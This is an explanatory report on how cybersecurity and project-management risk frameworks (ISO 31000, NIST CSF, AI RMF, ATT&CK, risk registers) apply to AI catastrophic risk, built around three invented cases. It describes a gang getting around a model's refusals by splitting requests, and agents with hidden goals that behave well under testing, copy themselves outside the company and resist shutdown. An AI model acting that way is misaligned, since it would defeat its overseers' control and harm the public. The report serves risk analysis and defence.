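# Cybersecurity and project-management risk frameworks applied to AI, and whether they capture catastrophic risk

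## What do security and project managers mean by risk, and what is an AI catastrophe?

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious it would be, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has agreed to accept. Security teams use it to protect computer systems and data, and project managers use it to keep work on schedule and within budget. Both have long-established tools, such as lists of known risks with a named person responsible for each, and many organisations now apply these tools to artificial intelligence (AI).

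It is less clear that the tools work for the largest harms AI might cause. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They encouraged AI developers to adopt the techniques but warned that these would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most risk standards for AI predate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management. Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several technical meanings, which cover different losses.

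American government documents also use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which has been the administration's name for all AI since an executive order of September 2026. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so it does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

### Three cases

Three invented cases cover the range from an ordinary failure to one without precedent.

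An insurer puts a customer-service chatbot on its website and connects it to its claims database. Because of a mistake in the identity check, the chatbot shows some customers the names, addresses and medical claims of others. No attacker is involved. The insurer notices after two weeks, when the records of 20,000 people have already leaked. It switches the chatbot off, informs the customers and pays compensation. The insurer can draw on plenty of experience in dealing with this chatbot leak, because companies were leaking customer data long before they had chatbots.

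In the hospital attack, a criminal gang uses an ordinary subscription to a capable AI model to find weak points in hospital networks and write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but the gang gets around this by splitting the work into pieces that look harmless. Forty hospitals lose access to their records for three weeks. Staff divert ambulances and postpone operations, and some patients die. Technicians eventually restore the computers. Criminals have attacked hospitals with ransomware many times without AI, but the model lets a small gang attack far more of them at once.

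In a loss-of-control scenario, a developer uses thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for its research. Training has given the agents goals the developer did not intend, and the developer's tests have not detected them. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company, gather money and computing power, and block attempts to shut them down. Millions of people die in the resulting disruption, and humans never regain the ability to switch the agents off. Nothing like this has happened. Koessler and Schuett describe how a highly capable system that accumulates resources in pursuit of power might eventually take control and sideline human concerns. Giella quotes an industry insider with the same worry, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without any constraint.

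### Four definitions of risk

The broadest definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, so a project that might finish early carries risk, as does one that might finish late. The objectives are those of whoever is managing the risk, since the guideline covers "risk faced by organizations". ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2023, and a draft of its successor, *Risk management* (2026), went to a committee ballot in January 2026.

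The definition contains no probability, which is an advantage for risks with no track record. In its separate vocabulary of risk terms, ISO (2022) describes uncertainty as a complete or partial lack of information and calls it the root source of risk. In ISO 31000, likelihood can be a measured frequency or a subjective judgement, expressed in numbers or words. A manager can therefore record loss of control over AI as a risk without claiming to know its probability.

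Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who draft standards that affect the safety of people, property or the environment. The guide defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, a definition that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues quote in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The definition dates back at least to the guide's 1999 edition, which is the source for the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. It leaves out beneficial outcomes and does not depend on an organisation's objectives.

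Guide 51's definition leaves open how to combine probability and severity. Many practitioners multiply them, which loses information. Suppose an analyst estimates a one-in-ten chance each year of an attack that closes one hospital, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that closes a hundred. Multiplying gives 0.1 closed hospitals a year in both cases (1/10 × 1 and 1/1,000 × 100). But a health service that can easily send patients elsewhere if one hospital closes may have nowhere to send them if a hundred close.

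In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed a definition that distinguishes such cases. As Touzet and colleagues summarise it, risk is a triplet of a scenario (*s*), its likelihood (*p*) and its consequences (*x*). A full statement of risk is a list of these triplets, (*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂) and so on. The two attacks above are separate entries in the list. The obvious weakness is that the list includes only scenarios somebody has thought of.

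Security teams commonly divide risk into threat (who or what could cause harm), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it happen) and impact (the resulting loss). A team can address each factor by blocking the attacker, repairing the weakness, or keeping backups to limit the loss. The scheme was developed with adversaries in mind, and Touzet and colleagues likewise treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes someone who intends it.

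How much the choice matters becomes plain when the developer of the model in the hospital attack sits down to assess its own risk.

| Definition | Risk consists of | What the developer would count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives | Lawsuits and lost customers, set against the income from selling the model; dead patients only so far as they affect the developer's objectives |
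| Guide 51 | The probability and severity of harm | Dead and injured patients and damaged hospital systems; no income |
| Kaplan and Garrick | Scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence | A separate entry for each way the attack could go, from one hospital to hundreds |
| Threat, vulnerability, impact | An adversary, a weakness and a loss | Possibly nothing, since the gang never broke into the developer's systems |

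A security team at one of the hospitals could easily describe the attack in its own scheme. The gang is the threat, an out-of-date server is the vulnerability, and closed wards are the impact. A team that guards the developer's network sees the gang as a paying customer. It can include the attack in its assessment by treating the model's weak refusals as a vulnerability and the patients' losses as an impact, but it has to choose to do so because the losses fall on people outside the company.

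Touzet and colleagues object to the ISO 31000 definition on similar grounds. They regard it as a tool for managing an organisation, which makes it less relevant to advanced AI, whose risks extend to society at large. They add that many experts dislike its inclusion of good outcomes. This is a fairer criticism of how a company might use the definition than of the definition itself. ISO allows for objectives in health, safety and the environment, and ISO 31000 counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder. A developer could adopt "nobody dies because of our model" as an objective and still follow the guideline. But nothing obliges it to, and companies cannot be certified against ISO 31000, which is only guidance. Ziosi and colleagues take the stages of their analysis from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content. That seems the right division for questions about catastrophe, since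 most of the people who would suffer worst are not the developer's shareholders or customers.

### The risk-management cycle

Standards differ much more in how they define risk than in the procedure they set out for managing it. In ISO 31000 and most similar standards, an organisation sets the scope, identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, monitors the result, and then repeats the process.

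Setting the scope means writing down what the system is for, who will use it, where its boundaries lie and the risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that a decision-maker has declared acceptable. Safety engineers may express the risk tolerance as a flat rule, such as Ziosi and colleagues' example that no single failure shall cause loss of life. In the chatbot leak, the insurer's scope would include the chatbot, its connection to the claims database and the customers who type into it. A narrow scope can exclude a disaster before anyone has assessed it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so the developer's analysts may never consider the hospital attack.

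Next the team looks for risks. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 lists historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of stakeholders as possible inputs. An insurer worried about leaks can use all of these, but there are no historical data on the loss of control, so the team has to rely on theory and judgement. The team enters what it finds in a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk an owner, a rating, planned responses and a status. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a chapter in an open textbook, tells organisations to enter emerging risks there too. Risks that nobody responsible has identified, the "unknown unknowns", do not appear in any register.

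Risk analysis means estimating likelihood and consequence. The estimates can be probabilities and sums of money, verbal categories such as "unlikely" and "severe", or scores that put numbers on those categories. Touzet and colleagues cite the British government's National Risk Register as an example of scoring. Officials there compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its categories of likelihood and severity. People disagree about whether such a grid has a sensible place for the very worst events.

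Analysts usually estimate a risk twice, with and without controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a large leak at one in five per year without an identity check and one in fifty with it. The insurer attributes the difference to the check, but may be overestimating the check's effect. ISO cautions that controls do not always have the effect their designers assume. In the chatbot leak, the check contained a mistake, so the true residual risk was much closer to one in five than the register showed.

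To evaluate the risk, the insurer compares the residual figure with its tolerance. If the board has set the limit at one in a hundred, one in fifty is too high even if the estimate is right, and the risk needs treatment. The company can improve the check, stop using the chatbot for medical claims, or abandon the project. It can also transfer the risk by buying insurance of its own, or ask the board to accept the risk as it stands. ISO calls all of these "treatment". Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" instead, to exclude transfer and acceptance, because neither reduces the harm. In the hospital attack, for example, a policy that pays the developer's legal bills would not help the patients.

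In the final step, monitoring, the organisation checks whether its controls work, records what happens and revises its earlier estimates. Much of the method's strength comes from this revision, since an insurer whose first estimate was poor can make a better one after the first leak. The method therefore relies on the organisation having another chance to use what it learned.

### Catastrophe and its causes

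Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Lawmakers have set other thresholds, which differ from one another. By Koessler and Schuett's definition, the loss of control is a catastrophe, but the chatbot leak and the hospital attack fall far short, even though the attack caused deaths.

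Existential risk, the extreme end of catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. It differs from other catastrophic risks not only in the number of deaths but also in whether recovery is possible. The survivors of a disaster that kills millions can investigate, rebuild and change the controls, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Product-safety assessors already consider recovery on a smaller scale. OPSS, Britain's product-safety office, describes a European scale that rates the severity of an injury partly by whether the victim can recover, and how far. The loss of control is irreversible, but whether it is existential depends on whether a world in which humans survive but never again control the agents counts as a permanent collapse.

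AI risks can be sorted by cause as well as by size. Koessler and Schuett adopt the distinction that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew in 2019 between misuse, accidents and structural risks. In misuse, people intend the harm, as the gang does in the hospital attack. Accidents are unintended, and they include both the chatbot leak, which began with a faulty identity check, and the loss of control, which began with goals that the developer never meant to instil. Structural risks arise from interactions among economic, political and social forces, and may have no single culprit or faulty part.

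An event can have more than one kind of cause. Suppose the developer in the loss-of-control example had cut its testing from six months to six weeks because a rival was about to release a similar system. The agents' behaviour would still be an accident, but the short testing would have a structural cause. Koessler and Schuett suggest that competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety may be a particularly important source of risk. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 defines a risk owner as someone with the "accountability and authority" to manage the risk. The developer's head of testing can own the gaps in the tests, but nobody at the company has authority over how fast its rivals move, which makes this competition awkward to enter in a risk register.

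## How is AI risk mapped onto cybersecurity frameworks?

The simplest way to describe AI risk in security terms is to fit AI into the existing scheme of threat, vulnerability and impact. *Understanding AI complexity through the Lens of Cybersecurity and Project Management Concepts*, an undated essay from the AI software vendor SymphonyAI, treats risk as the product of these three factors and counts anyone who gains from injury to the organisation as a threat. The writer thinks even AI practitioners lack a clear idea of the actual risks, and describes them as "less Hollywood-esque and more actuarial" than the film plot in which AI enslaves or kills humanity.

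Many of the essay's examples concern business competition. It classes a rival that uses AI to improve its marketing as a threat, and a firm's shortage of data scientists as a vulnerability. The writer calls the impact of ignoring AI "existential", meaning that the firm may become obsolete. This has little in common with existential risk to humanity, since a failed firm's customers can usually buy from somebody else. The writer also mentions criminals and terrorists who use AI to target their victims, which is close to the hospital attack. The essay mentions loss of control only as the film plot and doesn't argue that it is unlikely. It ends by promoting the company's own risk-detection products, and it focuses on losses that a customer might pay to avoid.

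Multiplying the factors causes another problem, because the product is zero whenever one factor is zero. Nobody attacks the insurer in the chatbot leak, so the formula, taken literally, gives zero threat and therefore zero risk for a breach that exposes 20,000 people's records. A real security team would still count the breach, but only by stretching "threat" to include honest customers.

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, produced a much more thorough mapping for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They decided that AI developers could not directly copy the nuclear power industry, which relies on several independent layers of defence, because reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs and serious accidents tend to follow the same course, from a core meltdown to the spread of radioactive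 material. Cybersecurity seemed a closer match because its practitioners deal with changing systems, some 20,000 newly disclosed weaknesses a year in common software, and adversaries who search for gaps. Ee and colleagues think it sensible that the field has never settled on one framework, given how varied and uncertain the problem is. They suggest that AI developers likewise combine three kinds of framework, organised by function, by stage of development and by attackers' techniques.

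### Mapping by function

Functions are broad categories of work that a risk programme has to cover. The best-known list in security is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. Version 2.0 has six functions, and the insurer with the leaking chatbot would need all of them:

- Govern: the board sets the risk tolerance and decides who answers for the chatbot.
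- Identify: staff list the chatbot, the claims database and the connection between them, and look for ways each could fail.
- Protect: engineers build safeguards, including the identity check.
- Detect: the insurer watches for signs that something has gone wrong, which in this case took two weeks.
- Respond: it switches the chatbot off and informs the customers.
- Recover: it repairs the check and restores the service, which assumes that there is a service left to restore.

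Govern is the newest of the six functions. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends making Govern central to all risk management.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, is a separate voluntary guide with four functions. In Map, an organization establishes the context in which people will use a system and identifies the risks that arise there. In Measure, it assesses and tracks those risks, and in Manage, it ranks them by projected impact and acts on them. Govern supports the other three by building a culture of risk management.

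If the developer of the model in the hospital attack had followed the AI RMF, its staff would have written down, under Map, who might use the model and for what, including crime. Under Measure, they would have tested how much the model helps a novice hacker and how easily its refusals fail. Under Manage, they would have decided what to fix, whether to release the model and how to watch for misuse afterwards. Under Govern, they would have settled in advance whether a tester who finds a serious problem can delay a release.

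The CSF mostly follows the stages of an incident on an organisation's own systems, while the AI RMF follows the stages of an assessment. The AI RMF also covers privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness as well as security, so it can better account for harm to outsiders. Ee and colleagues point out that neither framework focuses on catastrophic risk. Both are meant for organisations of every size and sector, most of which will never build anything that could kill millions of people.

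Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, identified the parts of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) that matter most for some AI developers. They advised these developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, look for errors that could affect many high-stakes uses at once, track important risks that nobody can measure yet, and repeat these checks before every major decision to proceed. Tracking unmeasured risks is especially relevant to loss of control, because a team that records only what it can test would leave out agents' hidden goals.

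A functional framework is good at exposing missing work. Ee and colleagues used the AI RMF, along with their own list of development stages, to examine the voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The companies had promised to test models before release, share safety information and protect their models from theft. Ee and colleagues found that the companies had promised much less on risk culture, on linking deployment decisions to risk assessment results, and on monitoring and incident response after release.

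It is less good at showing whether the work is adequate, because a developer can have something to report under every heading and still be open to a particular attack. Ee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such a general list makes it hard to prioritise. They also criticise the AI RMF for lacking a detailed catalogue of controls. Security teams have one in NIST's SP 800-53, which lists more than 1,000 controls in 20 families. One control, "least privilege", requires an organisation to give each user or program only the access its task needs. In 2023 nobody had compiled a comparable catalogue for the safety and security of frontier AI.

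### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has since started to develop the functional approach in more detail. It adapts the CSF to particular industries and topics through "community profiles", which identify the outcomes that matter most in each setting. It has already made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, NIST IR 8596), or the Cyber AI Profile, is a draft profile for AI. It assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. For each of the six CSF functions, it describes what AI changes, with separate considerations for three "focus areas".

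Secure covers protecting AI systems and the data, suppliers and infrastructure they depend on. Defend covers using AI for an organisation's own security, for example to pick out real attacks from a large number of alerts. Thwart covers withstanding attacks that use AI. Megas and colleagues think these attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, in how easily an adversary can launch them, and in how the AI can adapt during an attack.

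The insurer's chatbot falls under Secure, for which the draft lists customer-service systems as an example. The hospitals would turn to Thwart. The developer whose model the gang used has no such obvious category, because none of the three, as the draft describes them, covers harm that a paying customer does to somebody else. Secure would help the developer protect the model from theft and sabotage, Defend would help it use AI to defend its own network, and Thwart would help it withstand AI-assisted attacks on itself.

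Megas and colleagues explicitly place all considerations beyond cybersecurity out of scope. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, narrows the scope further by describing the three areas as sources of risk that affect "an organization's operational risk". The "SI" in the new name stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in mid-November the page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

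Because the profile is narrow, a security team can use it without first settling what society should do about AI. But executives or officials may take a completed profile as proof that an organisation has its AI risks under control. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may come to use the profile as a benchmark for diligence in cybersecurity. Such a benchmark would be a fair test of the insurer's defences, but it would be poorly suited to judging whether the developer should have sold the gang a subscription.

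Witte's draft applies the same point of view at board level. Each part of a business would keep a register of its technology risks, and managers would combine the registers into one enterprise-wide profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the registers cover AI alongside privacy, supply chains and ordinary cybersecurity, and express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The insurer's board could then compare the chatbot's risks with those of, say, a lawsuit or a warehouse fire. The developer's register could record the deaths in the hospital attack mainly as legal costs and bad publicity.

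NIST is also working on the catalogue that Ee and colleagues said was missing. Megas and colleagues describe its planned control overlays, which will adapt the SP 800-53 controls to generative AI, predictive AI, and AI agents working singly or in groups. Least privilege applies well to these systems. It would have kept the insurer's chatbot from reading medical claims it didn't need, and it could limit which machines a developer's agents can reach. But the overlays are for securing AI systems, and Ee and colleagues also asked for safety controls. A developer cannot use access controls to find out whether training has given its agents the wrong goals.

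*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes an AI RMF profile for AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. NIST is also revising the AI RMF, partly because the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Ee and colleagues name misinformation as a harm that frameworks built around attackers handle badly, so if the broader AI RMF dropped it, neither kind of framework would clearly cover it.

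### Mapping by stage of development

A second approach assigns safety tasks to each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to use. Software companies have done this with security for decades, and Microsoft made such practices mandatory for its developers in the early 2000s. Ee and colleagues propose six stages for frontier AI: planning the system, collecting the data, training and aligning the model (alignment means getting it to behave as intended), evaluating it, releasing it step by step, and operating and monitoring it.

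The main attraction is what programmers call "shifting left", which means dealing with problems as early as possible, since they become more expensive to fix as more work depends on them. The term comes from diagrams in which time runs from left to right. Ee and colleagues compare late fixes to finishing a skyscraper and then finding that nobody tested the steel. They thought the AI policy debate focused too much on the later stages, where developers test a finished model and patch what they find. In the loss-of-control case, the problem starts in training and the later tests miss it. A developer might do better to change how it trains the agents, or to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Ee and colleagues suggest for research on making pathogens.

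How far AI developers can shift left is uncertain. Aviation engineers write detailed requirements for what their software must do and trace each one to the code that carries it out. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that adapting this practice to AI would take a great deal of innovation, because it depends on humans being able to read the code. Engineers cannot work out a large model's behaviour from its billions of learned numbers the way they can from code.

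The timeline also has gaps. Governance and protection against disloyal staff belong to every stage, so a plan organized by stage can easily omit them. In 2023 the industry had no agreed list of stages or of the tasks in each. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has since filled part of this gap, for training and evaluation.

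A more serious weakness is that the timeline shows only the developer's own work. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside programmers quickly built autonomous agents on top of it. Ee and colleagues cite this as the kind of activity a developer may dismiss as "out of frame". The criminals in the hospital attack do something similar when they split their project into harmless-looking requests. Even if everything the developer does before release goes to plan, its first chance to notice the gang comes in the final stage, when it monitors how customers use the model.

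### Mapping by attackers' techniques

Security teams can also start from what attackers do. The standard reference is ATT&CK, a public database that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles from published reports of real attacks. In 2023 it listed 14 tactics, or attackers' aims, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and more than 300 techniques for achieving them. A hospital could look up the methods of a known ransomware gang, imitate them on its own network and see which ones its staff notice.

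Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized companies in Britain, the United States and Australia, in which 81 per cent used ATT&CK but only 57 per cent found it helpful for locating gaps in their security tools. Many had trouble connecting ATT&CK's techniques to the products and alerts they had. ATT&CK also does not rank techniques by importance, because their importance depends on who is defending what.

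MITRE's ATLAS serves the same purpose for attacks on machine-learning systems. Its techniques include poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. As of 2023, ATLAS borrowed its tactics from ATT&CK, which Ee and colleagues thought was an imperfect fit. A spy who breaks into a company's network may spend months extending his access, while someone attacking a chatbot can often just type a cleverly worded message.

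Ee and colleagues' larger objection was that ATLAS dealt mainly with "effect on model", meaning attacks that make an AI system misbehave. Describing the hospital attack requires covering "effect on world", meaning what criminals do to others with a model's help. In August 2023, ATLAS had a single general entry for this, "System Misuse for External Effect". Ee and colleagues proposed a second database to cover techniques such as automated phishing and using agents to find weaknesses in software. They advised its owners to think hard about restricting access, since attackers could also learn from the entries.

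A later case supports this worry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes it in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In June 2026, an attacker set several AI agents to collect new techniques from security research, match them to known cybersecurity frameworks and test malicious code against commercial security products. Criminals can therefore use the defenders' classifications to organise their own work. Thousands of defenders use the same material, so the case does not settle whether to publish it, but it is a reason to hold back the most dangerous entries.

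A draft that NIST (2026) released in November, open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks on models by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes a new index for attacks on AI agents. Because these are attacks by somebody else, the classification is more useful when a criminal hijacks the developer's agents than when the agents act on goals of their own.

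Ee and colleagues try to include the second possibility by treating autonomous AI systems as a kind of malicious actor. This has some merit, because a defender who assumes that the agents will search for gaps will build stronger barriers than one who expects only random faults. But a catalogue like ATT&CK gets its authority from recorded attacks, and there is no record of agents permanently escaping human control, so entries about such escapes would have to come from experiments and theory.

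### Finding and scoring weaknesses

STRIDE is a checklist for designing a system. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have). Designers go through a diagram of the system and consider each item at every point where data enters or leaves. At the link between the chatbot and the claims database, "information disclosure" would have led the insurer's team to ask whether one customer could see another's records. The checklist would have worked even though no attacker was involved, because most of its items describe what goes wrong, regardless of who is responsible.

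The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10, so that a team with hundreds of flaws can decide which to repair first. The base score depends on how easily someone can exploit the flaw and on whether doing so exposes, alters or disables anything. The insurer's faulty identity check is simple to exploit over the internet, requires only a customer's login, and exposes confidential data without changing or disabling anything. Its base score under version 3.1 is 6.5, or "medium". The base score doesn't measure losses, so it would be the same if two million people's records had leaked instead of 20,000. The insurer has to estimate its losses another way, such as with FAIR, a method that expresses cyber losses in money.

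The AI Vulnerabilities Scoring System (AIVSS) is a counterpart for weaknesses in AI systems, which are harder to score because the same weakness can have very different consequences. A trick that bypasses a model's refusals may produce an offensive poem for one user and working ransomware for another.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reviewed these tools as possible foundations for estimating catastrophic risks from AI. They judged that the tools suit human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly. Fast progress in AI can change those abilities quickly, so a beginner may be able to exploit a flaw in June that only an expert could exploit in January. The tools also cannot show the steps by which a specific model ability leads to a specific attack, and they do not cover AI systems that attack on their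 own initiative. These limits matter little for the chatbot leak, but in the hospital attack they mean that a developer cannot work out from ATT&CK and CVSS alone how many more hospitals a better model would put at risk.

### The three cases in security terms

The table below translates five basic security terms into each of the three cases. A dagger (†) marks the places where the translation strains.

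| Security term | Chatbot leak | Hospital attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset (what needs protecting) | Customers' names, addresses and medical claims | For the hospitals, their records and their ability to treat patients; for the developer, patients it has never dealt with † | The developer's computers and models, but also the society outside the company † |
| Threat | Nobody; customers see the records by accident † | The gang | The developer's own agents † |
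| Vulnerability | The faulty identity check | For the hospitals, outdated software; for the developer, refusals that clever users can get around † | Unintended goals from training, which the tests missed † |
| Control | A corrected check, and no access to medical claims | For the hospitals, software updates and offline backups; for the developer, better refusals and monitoring of accounts | Tests, limits on access and a way to shut the agents down, all of which the agents may resist † |
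| Incident | A data breach with a beginning and an end | Forty ransomware incidents for the hospitals; misuse without a break-in for the developer † | Possibly invisible at first, and it never ends † |

Hospitals' risks are the easiest to map onto cybersecurity frameworks, and ordinary controls would help a great deal. GAO reports that in February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. The attacker got into devices with stolen login details, helped by weak passwords and the lack of a second login step. AI increased the attack's reach, but security teams have known how to fix these weaknesses for years, and hospitals can turn on two-step login without a new theory of AI risk.

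For the developer, the main difficulty is with the term "asset". Security teams normally start from a list of what their organisation owns or looks after, which doesn't include the hospitals' patients. A developer can add them, much as it can adopt the safety of outsiders as an objective under ISO 31000, but its security staff have no authority over the hospitals' servers and may not learn that an attack took place. They can control only the model and its users' accounts. The term "vulnerability" also fits awkwardly. An engineer can correct a faulty identity check and confirm that it now works, but refusals come from training, and a model that resists every known trick may still fail against a new one.

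All five terms have to be stretched to cover loss of control, "control" perhaps the most. Unlike a backup, the agents may try to defeat the developer who made them. They could behave well while the developer is testing them, or copy themselves elsewhere before anyone can switch them off. The developer's figure for residual risk would then be too low, as the insurer's was.

Officials have begun to widen the meaning of "incident". NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents, without instructions from their operator or an attacker, take significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 attendees discussed misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines for responding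 to security incidents. A developer that follows the wider definition would at least have a name and a procedure for an agent that copies itself outside the company, but it would first have to detect the agent.

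## How do project managers' tools handle AI risks, foreseen and unforeseen?

Project managers also rely on the risk register. Besides an owner, a rating and a planned response, each entry usually has a trigger (the sign that trouble is starting), a reserve of money or staff time for the response, and a date for the next review.

In the chatbot leak, the insurer's head of customer service might own the risk, and the trigger might be the first complaint from a customer who saw a stranger's medical claims. The owner could then switch the chatbot off without waiting for a meeting, and use the reserve to pay investigators and write to customers. If somebody had complained on the second day, the leak could have lasted less than two weeks.

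*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8286r1) offers a template for security registers. The template has no column for triggers, but the guide provides for a reserve that staff use "if a risk is triggered". Quinn and colleagues want each risk described as a cause and its effect. "Floods" is too vague to analyse, but staff can estimate the chance that a hurricane floods the data centre and ruins its servers. Likewise, an engineer can do little with "rogue AI" but can test whether agents with access to the company's cloud account can copy themselves to rented computers.

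The guide's filled-in example gives likelihood and impact as fractions and multiplies them to get exposure. A ransomware attack on financial systems scores 0.9 for each, an exposure of about 80 per cent, and the imaginary organisation spends $3.7 million on backups and on dividing up its network. A computer stolen from the reception area scores 0.75 for likelihood and 0.1 for impact, an exposure of 7.5 per cent, and the organisation accepts the risk. If impact cannot exceed 1, losing control of an AI system, with a likelihood of one in a hundred, would score at most 1 per cent, well below the stolen computer. Quinn and colleagues warn against leaving risks out arbitrarily, but they let an organisation set a minimum exposure for inclusion. A developer that applied such a minimum mechanically could leave out the risk with the highest impact.

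Reserves and reviews also work best for risks that end. Owners can release a reserve once the danger has passed, and Quinn and colleagues suggest reviewing the register every year and archiving risks that no longer apply, with evidence. They also advise checking the archive for risks that have come back. The insurer can archive the leak risk when it retires the chatbot. The developer in the loss-of-control case has no comparable date, because it must reassess the risk with each more capable model.

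### From one team's register to the whole enterprise

In a large organisation, the people who know most about a risk rarely control the budget. In both this guide and Witte's draft, NIST therefore recommends passing risk registers upwards, starting with one for each important system. Risk officers at each level group similar entries, convert them to a common scale and decide which ones the next level needs to see. They need a common scale because one department's "high" may be another's "moderate". At the top, the security entries join those on finance, law and staffing in an enterprise risk register. Executives then select the most important entries for a shorter enterprise risk profile, and send budgets and limits on risk back down.

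Combining risk registers could bring together warnings that mean little separately. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a register that lists a website failure and a help-desk failure, and may need a third entry for the chance that both happen at once. At an AI developer, the testing team might record that its tests are weak at detecting hidden goals, while the product team records that the release date is now earlier. An officer who sees both registers has more reason to worry than either team.

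But a rare risk reaches executives only if it is selected at every level below them. Executives also tend to compare risks in money, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. In the developer's accounts, an irreversible loss of control would therefore cost about as much as an ordinary bankruptcy. Quinn and colleagues let senior officials adjust the likelihood and impact figures they receive, and point out that recent natural disasters have done far more damage than people first expected. A worried executive could therefore move a catastrophe up the list, though the calculations would give them no reason to do so.

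### A register for frontier AI

Risk register entries about AI go out of date quickly, since safeguards that are adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose a register that accounts for this. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Each entry has an owner, an action plan, the inherent and residual risk of the company's riskiest model, and two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators are proxies for the level of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Key control indicators are proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around the model's refusals.

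The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs, each with a risk threshold and a control threshold. In a fictional example, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (the risk threshold), its developer must maintain "level 3" security against theft (the control threshold). This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent (the risk tolerance). Fixing any two of these three values determines the third. If the developer cannot meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

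To use invented figures, suppose a model without safeguards would give criminals a 10 per cent chance each year of carrying out a major attack on hospitals, and the tolerance is 1 per cent. The safeguards must stop nine attacks in ten. If the next model raises the chance to 50 per cent, they must stop 49 in 50. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

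The hard part is connecting a test score to real-world harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They admit that researchers still know too little about how the harms would happen, and that existing methods cannot rigorously prove that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The paired thresholds still improve on a rating alone, because the developer commits in advance to a specific action.

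The short sample entries below cover the three test cases and use invented details. The insurer would write the first, and the developers would write the other two.

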